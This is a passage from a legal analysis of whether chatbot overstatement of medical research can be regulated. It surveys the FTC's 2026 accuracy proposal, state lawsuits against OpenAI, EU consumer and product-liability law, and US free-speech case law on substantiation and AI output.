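The case is harder if a chatbot writes, without payment, that X lowers blood pressure in older adults, and an advertisement for X, perhaps only a picture and a price, appears directly below. Some readers would probably take the two together as evidence that X works, and the FTC judges advertising by the net impression it leaves. The seller could reply that it neither wrote the answer nor knew what it would contain. A regulator would have a better case if the system had matched the advertisement to the favorable answer and not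 just to the topic.

### The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in the answers of general AI assistants, as President Trump had ordered in December 2025. The order targeted state laws that, in the administration's view, force developers to alter truthful answers. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) warned that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort answers to serve undisclosed ideological objectives.

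The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems try to give users faithful and accurate answers, so users expect such answers. Secretly training a model to pursue some other objective is deceptive because it violates that expectation. A developer can avoid liability by disclosing the objective, but the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, and a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

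The FTC excludes ordinary hallucinations because they come from limits of technology and resources, not from a decision to pursue a hidden objective. But a company that misstates how often its model hallucinates, as Texas alleged Pieces did, may still be deceiving people, so the exclusion would not have protected it from that accusation.

Most overstatement in AI research summaries would probably fall under the exclusion. If a model writes "X lowers blood pressure" because the people who rated its answers in training preferred confident ones, nobody at the company intended the error, and it had no ideological purpose. Under ordinary advertising law, a company that sincerely believed that claim would still need evidence before publishing it.

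It is also difficult to separate a technical limit from a design decision. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique of the proposal by the law firm ZwillGen, points out that developers choose when a model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty, and that this choice affects how often it hallucinates. Research by Peters and Chin-Yee supports this point, since they reduced overstatement just by changing the temperature setting.

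In a joint comment, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and 20 other attorneys general warn against a sweeping exclusion, arguing that as the technology improves, hallucinations may become avoidable and result from developers' design choices. The exclusion also covers resource limits, so a developer could argue that it had a way to catch overstatements but that running it on every answer cost too much. The FTC also considers cost under its usual substantiation rule, but weighs it against the harm a false claim could do.

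Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, supports the exclusion and would expand it. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that AI companies must substantiate specific claims about what their products can do. But Sayyed argues that the agency wrongly assumes the whole industry has made one implied promise of accuracy. Some of the agency's evidence consists of slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket," which the law normally treats as puffery, or exaggeration that consumers do not take seriously. Sayyed wants the agency to produce surveys or copy tests showing that users infer this promise from such slogans.

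The FTC also cites a figure that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show that users rely on the answers, but not what they believe about a developer's objectives in training. They might expect a model to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

Sayyed would limit the policy to verifiable facts, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it identified. The policy could still cover some research summaries, because a list of citations suggests that the system read the cited pages, which is often untrue. An investigator could check the system's records to see whether it read them, without deciding whether its medical conclusion was correct.

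Other replies focus on the conflict with state law. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which the agency thinks could push developers to change their models' answers to avoid discriminatory results. EPIC, a privacy research group, argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law and AI systems not to discriminate, so obeying a state law cannot be deceptive. The attorneys general add that developers have no neutral output to distort, since every model reflects choices about data and training. But they agree with the FTC that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models and that the companies can be held to those statements.

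Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object mainly on free speech grounds. They also argue in their *Comments* (2026) that accuracy makes sense for a medical classifier with known right answers, or for an individual fact, but not for a language model's behavior as a whole. This is a good objection to a general duty to give the "best" answer. It has less force against a substantiation rule for research, because "the trial found no significant difference" is an individual fact that a tester can check.

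ZwillGen's lawyers think the FTC already has a workable test, which is to ask what a company claims about its system and whether it has evidence for those claims. The agency's own premise also supports this test. If fluent answers do carry an implied promise of accuracy, the developer should already have test results to support that promise, whatever causes the errors. The proposal does not make this argument. To use it, the FTC would need the evidence about users' beliefs that Sayyed finds missing.

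The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August 2026. Even a final version would not create a new legal duty. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

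### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They complain, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

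The suits are only partly about accuracy. Bad medical advice can serve as evidence that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, which is a familiar consumer protection claim. A court could accept this argument without deciding that OpenAI needs evidence for every medical sentence ChatGPT writes. The argument also works better for dangerous advice than for mild overstatement, since few people would call a chatbot unsafe for exaggerating the results of one small trial.

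### European law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 contains a rule much like the FTC's. Under Article 12, courts or authorities must be able to require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim. If the trader produces none, or too little, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate. An AI company that advertised a low hallucination rate in Europe could have to prove that claim.

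The directive's effect on the answers themselves is less certain, because it covers only practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. In 2015, the Court of Justice held that a Hungarian cable company had engaged in a misleading practice by giving a single customer wrong information about a billing period, even if the error was unintentional. A chatbot also gives its answers to one person at a time. But in 2013 the same court refused to apply the directive to a newspaper publisher that printed articles sponsored by other companies, because the articles did not promote the newspaper. A chatbot's answer may resemble those articles in not promoting the AI company's product, although for a paying subscriber the answers are the product.

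The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so someone injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But according to its introductory text, information is not a product, and the directive does not cover the content of digital files such as e-books.

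The Court of Justice had made a similar distinction in 2021. An Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the physical newspaper.

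Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like the newspaper's advice or a software fault. Suppose a patient reads that X lowers blood pressure in older adults, stops taking a prescribed medicine and has a stroke. The patient could argue that a system that regularly overstates research is defective. The developer would reply that the harm came from information. The patient would also need to prove that the answer caused the stroke. Most readers of an overstated summary suffer no injury covered by the directive.

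The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare the metrics (Article 15). This category includes certain medical devices and listed uses such as sorting emergency patients. Answering general questions about research is not on the list. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and, for the most powerful models, assess serious risks, but the act does not require the models' ordinary answers to be accurate.

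In September 2025, a medical association asked the regional court in Frankfurt, Germany, to stop Google under competition law from showing an AI overview about penis-lengthening surgery that the association considered wrong. The court accepted that false answers from a dominant search engine could unlawfully obstruct doctors who compete for patients' attention online, but it rejected the request because the overview, read as a whole, was not false. Reading the whole text resembles the FTC's net impression test, but here the association had to show an error, and Google did not have to show that it had evidence.

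### Two proposals for a new duty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes holding AI systems to a stricter standard than people. The systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods," statements they should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. Institutions would certify systems before release and rule on complaints afterwards. Because the standard depends on what current systems can recognize, it would become stricter as they improve. That would address the attorneys general's worry that hallucinations would be permanently excused.

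Some AI errors about research already look negligent by this standard, since the systems Zyskind tested could usually identify their own wrong claims when asked to check them. The sentence about X is harder to judge because it may be true. A reviewer could reasonably put its chance of being false at 50% or 80%, depending on what is known about similar substances, and Evans and colleagues' standard would then require deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under the reasonable basis rule, a tester would find the sentence unsupported by comparing it with the evidence, without estimating the probability that X works.

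In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) address subtler errors, which they call "careless speech". The term covers confident, plausible answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information, including answers that oversimplify or leave out uncertainty. It is closer to overstatement than "negligent falsehood" is. They worry less about one disastrous answer than about gradual damage to science, education and shared knowledge. They find that duties to tell the truth in European law cover only particular sectors or speakers, and they propose a duty for the developers of language models.

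Private lawsuits would do little about gradual damage. If a million people each become slightly too confident in a claim, perhaps none of them has a loss worth suing over, so a public authority would have to enforce the duty.

Someone would also have to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that governments or companies could capture the institutions that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship or propaganda. This danger is obvious in politics, but medicine has unresolved disputes too, and an official list of truths could lag behind new trials, as a drug label can. A duty to have evidence would reduce the problem, because both sides of a scientific dispute could describe their studies accurately, but a regulator would still have to decide which studies are good enough.

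Either duty could also push developers towards vague answers, so it would have to cover important omissions as well as overstatements, as US drug promotion law already does.

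## Free speech limits on requiring evidence for statements

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including by requiring speakers to have evidence for their statements. Courts let the FTC and the FDA enforce such requirements mainly because the agencies apply them to companies promoting their own products. OpenAI does not sell Substance X, so that reason would not apply to a law requiring it to have evidence for what ChatGPT writes about X.

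### Why advertising gets less protection

Until the 1970s, the Supreme Court left advertising almost unprotected. In 1976 it struck down a Virginia ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. According to *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026), the Court based this decision on the customer's interest in the information, which could be keener than an interest in political debate. Advertising still gets less protection than other speech. The Court reasoned that a company can easily check claims about its own product, and that the hope of profit will keep it advertising even under strict rules.

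The core of commercial speech is speech that proposes a sale, but the category is somewhat wider. In 1983 the Court treated a condom maker's pamphlets about venereal disease as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to particular products and had an economic motive, even though they also discussed public health.

Courts test restrictions on commercial speech in four steps, which come from *Central Hudson* (1980):

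1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails this step, the government may ban it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary. Later rulings ask for a reasonable fit, not the mildest possible rule.

New York had banned electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban advanced it. But the ban also covered advertisements for efficient devices such as heat pumps, so it failed the fourth step.

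Most substantiation cases end at the first step. If, as the FTC reasons, a claim implies that the company has evidence for it, then a claim made without evidence is misleading and the agency may stop it. The slogan "clinically shown to lower blood pressure after 60" would fail at this step. The harder cases involve statements that are accurate or could be made accurate with a few more words.

| Case | What the speaker wanted to claim | What the court allowed | What the government could still forbid |
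|---|---|---|---|
| *Pearson* (1999) | Supplements may reduce the risk of certain diseases | Claims that a disclaimer can keep from misleading | Claims that no disclaimer can correct |
| *Caronia* (2012) | An approved drug helps with unapproved conditions | Truthful promotion of a lawful use | False or misleading promotion |
| *Amarin* (2015) | A drug lowers blood fats in an unapproved group of patients | Particular statements with disclosures | Misleading versions of the same statements |
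| *POM Wonderful* (2015) | Pomegranate juice treats or prevents disease | Future disease claims with one sound randomized trial | Disease claims without one |

In *Pearson*, the FDA argued that any health claim without significant scientific agreement was inherently misleading because shoppers could not judge the evidence. The D.C. Circuit called this "almost frivolous." It accepted that the FDA had a substantial interest in protecting health and preventing fraud, but found a total ban excessive if a disclaimer would be enough. The later experiments on shoppers cast doubt on whether disclaimers are enough.

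Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, promoted the narcolepsy drug Xyrem for other conditions to a doctor who was secretly working with investigators. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into commerce. The Second Circuit overturned the conviction by two votes to one. Doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, so the majority doubted that keeping truthful information from them would protect patients. It also listed less restrictive measures, such as warnings and disclaimers. The ruling binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

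Amarin relied on *Caronia* to sue the FDA before the agency could act against it. The FDA had approved Vascepa, a purified fish oil drug, for people with very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. A trial showed that it also lowered triglycerides in people with less extreme levels who were taking statins. The FDA refused to approve that use because nobody had shown that the reduction prevented heart attacks. A federal judge in New York reviewed Amarin's proposed statements and disclosures in detail, then let the company tell doctors about the trial. Amarin would also tell doctors that the drug's effect on heart disease was still unknown. The judge warned that a fair statement could become misleading as new studies appeared.

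In 2015, Amarin had evidence only about Vascepa's effect on triglycerides. The ruling let it describe that evidence without claiming that the drug prevented heart attacks or other serious events. A later trial of more than 8,000 patients found fewer heart attacks and other serious events with Vascepa, and the FDA widened its approval in 2019.

The D.C. Circuit held that POM's existing advertisements had no First Amendment protection because they were deceptive, but it applied *Central Hudson* to the FTC's order about future claims. It found that requiring one randomized trial was a reasonable fit under that test, but requiring two was not. None of these rulings would protect the slogan about X, though they would protect a company that advertised that X had missed its primary outcome in a small trial.

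### Speakers who do not sell the product

A scientific article can help sell a drug without being an advertisement. ONY makes Infasurf, a drug that helps premature babies breathe. The maker of a rival drug, Curosurf, paid for a study of hospital records. The study's authors reported in a peer-reviewed journal that fewer babies died with Curosurf. ONY sued for false advertising, alleging that the authors had left out data on how long the babies stayed in the hospital.

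In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of ONY's suit over a scientific article. The court protected conclusions that authors draw from genuine data on a subject of legitimate scientific disagreement, as long as they accurately describe the data and methods. Other scientists can then judge whether the conclusions follow. The companies behind Curosurf could also quote the article in their marketing if they did not mislead readers about its conclusions.

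Suppose researchers had concluded that "X lowers blood pressure in older adults." A chatbot that attributed this conclusion to them would be quoting the article much as the companies in *ONY* did. If it stated the conclusion as fact without attribution, *ONY* would offer less support, because the reader would see neither the data nor the methods. *ONY* was also a competitor's suit over falsity, so it did not decide how much evidence the FTC can demand from an advertiser.

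Outside advertising, the government can seldom punish a statement just for being false. In *Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled in favor of a man convicted of falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor. ICLE, a law and economics research center, cites this case to argue that the FTC cannot treat an inaccurate chatbot answer as a consumer injury in itself. The precedent is weaker than this argument suggests, because only four justices applied the strictest test and two others applied a milder one.

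The government may still punish fraud, but ICLE points out that the government then carries the full burden of proof and must show more than a false statement. These requirements would remove the main advantage of a substantiation rule, which is that the FTC can win by showing a gap in the company's evidence.

Licensed professionals also have more protection than regulators once assumed. Colorado barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 8–1 that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated speech by viewpoint and that the lower courts had tested it too leniently. The Court refused to create a less protected category for speech that a state considers substandard care.

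Colorado compared its law to malpractice suits. The Court replied that a malpractice claim requires exacting proof that a breach of duty injured someone, which leaves room for protected speech. Under its law, Colorado could fine a counselor or take away a license for expressing the forbidden view. Like Colorado's law, a duty to have evidence for each medical statement would apply even if nobody was hurt. But it need not favor a viewpoint, since "X works" and "X does not work" would both need evidence. A rule that covered understatement as well as overstatement would be easier to defend as viewpoint-neutral, but it would still regulate content.

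Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) expects the *Chiles* decision to affect other laws on medical practice. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* objects that the ruling dramatically shrinks the authority to enforce professional standards. If a state has trouble punishing a counselor for poor advice, it will probably have as much trouble punishing a chatbot's developer, unless the chatbot's answers are not speech.

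### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on social media. It explained that platforms engage in protected expression when they choose and arrange the posts in their main feeds, and that the government may not rebalance those choices. Justice Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ if a company left such choices to a language model, because then perhaps no person would have made an expressive decision.

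Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, relied on that opinion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. The company argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games without explaining how they were alike. FIRE, a free speech group, calls the analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that the words "at this stage" invited the company to try again.

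Even *Garcia* is of limited help to a regulator who wants to require evidence for every sentence. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about defects such as missing age checks, not for claims about its ideas or expressions. An objection to "X lowers blood pressure in older adults" is about what the sentence expresses. Conway also let a deceptive practices claim proceed, partly because some chatbot characters insisted they were real people. Those statements misdescribed the product itself, so that claim is closer to ordinary advertising law.

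The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In July, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that courts had given no definitive guidance on that question. It has come up again in a suit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, alleges that ChatGPT helped plan it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

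Courts can hear defamation cases without deciding whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. The court reasoned in part that a reasonable reader, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, would not have taken the statement as fact. The FTC would give a general warning much less weight in an advertisement. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines Starbuck's unusual theory for proving "actual malice," meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the risk that they were. Defamation law would seldom reach overstated research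 summaries, because few of them damage anyone's reputation.

Critics of speech protection for AI output argue that a language model has no intention to communicate. Dobson Santiago replies that this does not matter, because the First Amendment also protects readers. In 1965, the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda without deciding whether the foreign governments that sent it had any rights. By the same logic, a patient may have a right to read an answer about X even if ChatGPT has no right to write it. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) also argues that AI output is speech, not conduct.

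Dobson Santiago would still allow suits over a system's functional design, but admits that a chatbot's design and its words can be hard to separate. An AI research summarizer that cites pages it never opened has a design fault that is easier to separate from its words.

### The dispute over official accuracy standards

Critics raised these arguments against the FTC's 2026 proposal on secretly steering AI answers away from accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) compare it to telling newspapers that, because they promise the truth, they must change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer that satisfies the government. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warn against making the FTC an "arbiter of truth." They ask whether the agency could also prosecute Fox News for its old slogan, "Fair & Balanced."

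The FTC faced the same complaint in 2004 and declined to act. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, explained that judging news content was a "task the First Amendment leaves to the American people," according to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026).

These critics have different politics, but they all fear what the agency's next leaders might do. Public Knowledge and its partners warn that a future commission could use the same power against answers about vaccine safety or climate science. Mike Masnick reports on Techdirt that the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit in June 2026, a month after a federal court found that the agency's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. Masnick strongly opposes the suit, but the dispute shows how the FTC can use consumer law against an organization that mainly provides medical information.

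A rule against overstatement reduces this danger but does not remove it. Even experienced reviewers often disagree when they grade evidence, so an official could choose the stricter grade for unwelcome conclusions and the more lenient one for others.

FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of chatbots is a consumer protection issue because consumers rely on them for legal, financial and medical decisions. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants courts to hold the companies accountable for real harm. Reliance alone is not enough to justify regulation, since people also rely on newspapers and medical books. Supporters of regulation have a better argument when a developer attracts customers by promising reliability, because that promise is commercial speech.

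Inserra and colleagues object that a randomized trial could not confirm promises such as "truth-seeking." They are right about that slogan, but experts could test a claim such as "accurate summaries of medical research." Inserra and colleagues accept that the FTC may act against a company that promises scientifically provable benefits without evidence. Public Knowledge and its partners approve of the Workado case for a similar reason.

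### Which rules could survive

A law requiring evidence for every chatbot answer would be hard to defend if the answers are fully protected speech. The government would have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and a court would ask why audits or disclosures were not enough. The law might also reduce useful speech, because a developer could avoid the risk by making its chatbot refuse medical questions, whereas an advertiser cannot as easily stop talking about its own product.

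Rules on advertised accuracy would remain valid however courts classify the AI's answers, because they apply to the developer's sales claims, which are commercial speech. A developer could still avoid these rules by no longer advertising accuracy.

Governments may also require some disclosures. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer who advertised "no legal fees" for clients who lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information of this kind in advertising. But in 2018 the Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics opposed to abortion post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. Sayyed applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a company could be required to describe a system's objectives accurately, but that the FTC should not force it to adopt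 the agency's description of those objectives as "ideology."

A duty to publish the share of cited pages that a system opened would probably survive a free speech challenge, because the number can be checked against computer records. A duty to publish an overstatement rate is more legally risky. Testers still disagree over whether a change of tense alone counts as an error, so a developer could call the rate controversial. Public Knowledge and its partners think that current benchmarks are too flawed to be mandatory, but that companies could use them to support claims they already make. They favor "model cards," which summarize technical facts about a model, and possibly disclosing system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions to the model. These prompts already exist, so disclosure would not force the company to express a new opinion.

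Liability for harm can survive a free speech challenge if the plaintiff proves fault and injury, as in a malpractice suit. Such suits are less likely to succeed over published information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy and that product liability law did not cover the book's ideas. Unlike that publisher, an AI developer builds the system that writes the text and can test it for recurring faults. A patient injured by relying on the sentence about X would have a stronger case with evidence that the developer had found such a fault and not fixed it.

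A public hospital has more freedom as a customer. It could choose to buy only systems that overstate fewer than 2% of trial results in an agreed test, and cancel the contract if a system did worse. Public Knowledge and its partners accept that the government may generally choose what speech it buys. But the contract should cover only the product the hospital uses. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal AIDS money adopt the government's position on prostitution as their own. A contract that dictated how a developer's chatbot answered all its other customers could face a similar challenge.

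Private companies may adopt a substantiation standard without raising a First Amendment issue, since the amendment restricts only the government. But if officials threaten developers who refuse to adopt the standard, courts may treat it as censorship. If a developer advertises that it meets the standard, the FTC can ask for evidence that it does.

### The balance in Europe

European courts weigh freedom of expression against the protection of health and accept broader limits on advertising. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a ban that stopped Neptune Distribution, a French company, from advertising its mineral water as low in salt. The water contained a lot of sodium, mostly as sodium bicarbonate rather than table salt. The court reasoned that even accurate information about table salt could mislead shoppers about the total sodium, and that scientists had not ruled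 out that sodium bicarbonate also raises blood pressure. Under *Pearson*, a US agency would first have had to consider a disclaimer. The EU's ban on unlisted health claims would face the same objection in a US court, because it covers even accurate claims with their limits fully stated.

People who sell nothing have more protection in Europe too. Hans Hertel, a retired Swiss scientist, drew alarming conclusions about microwaved food from a study of eight people. Swiss courts forbade him to state that such food endangered health. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated his freedom of expression. It found it unreasonable to allow only generally accepted ideas on a subject where certainty was unlikely. Hertel's evidence was weaker than the trial of X. But his case differs from that of software answering a patient's private question, because he was arguing for his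 own view in a public debate.
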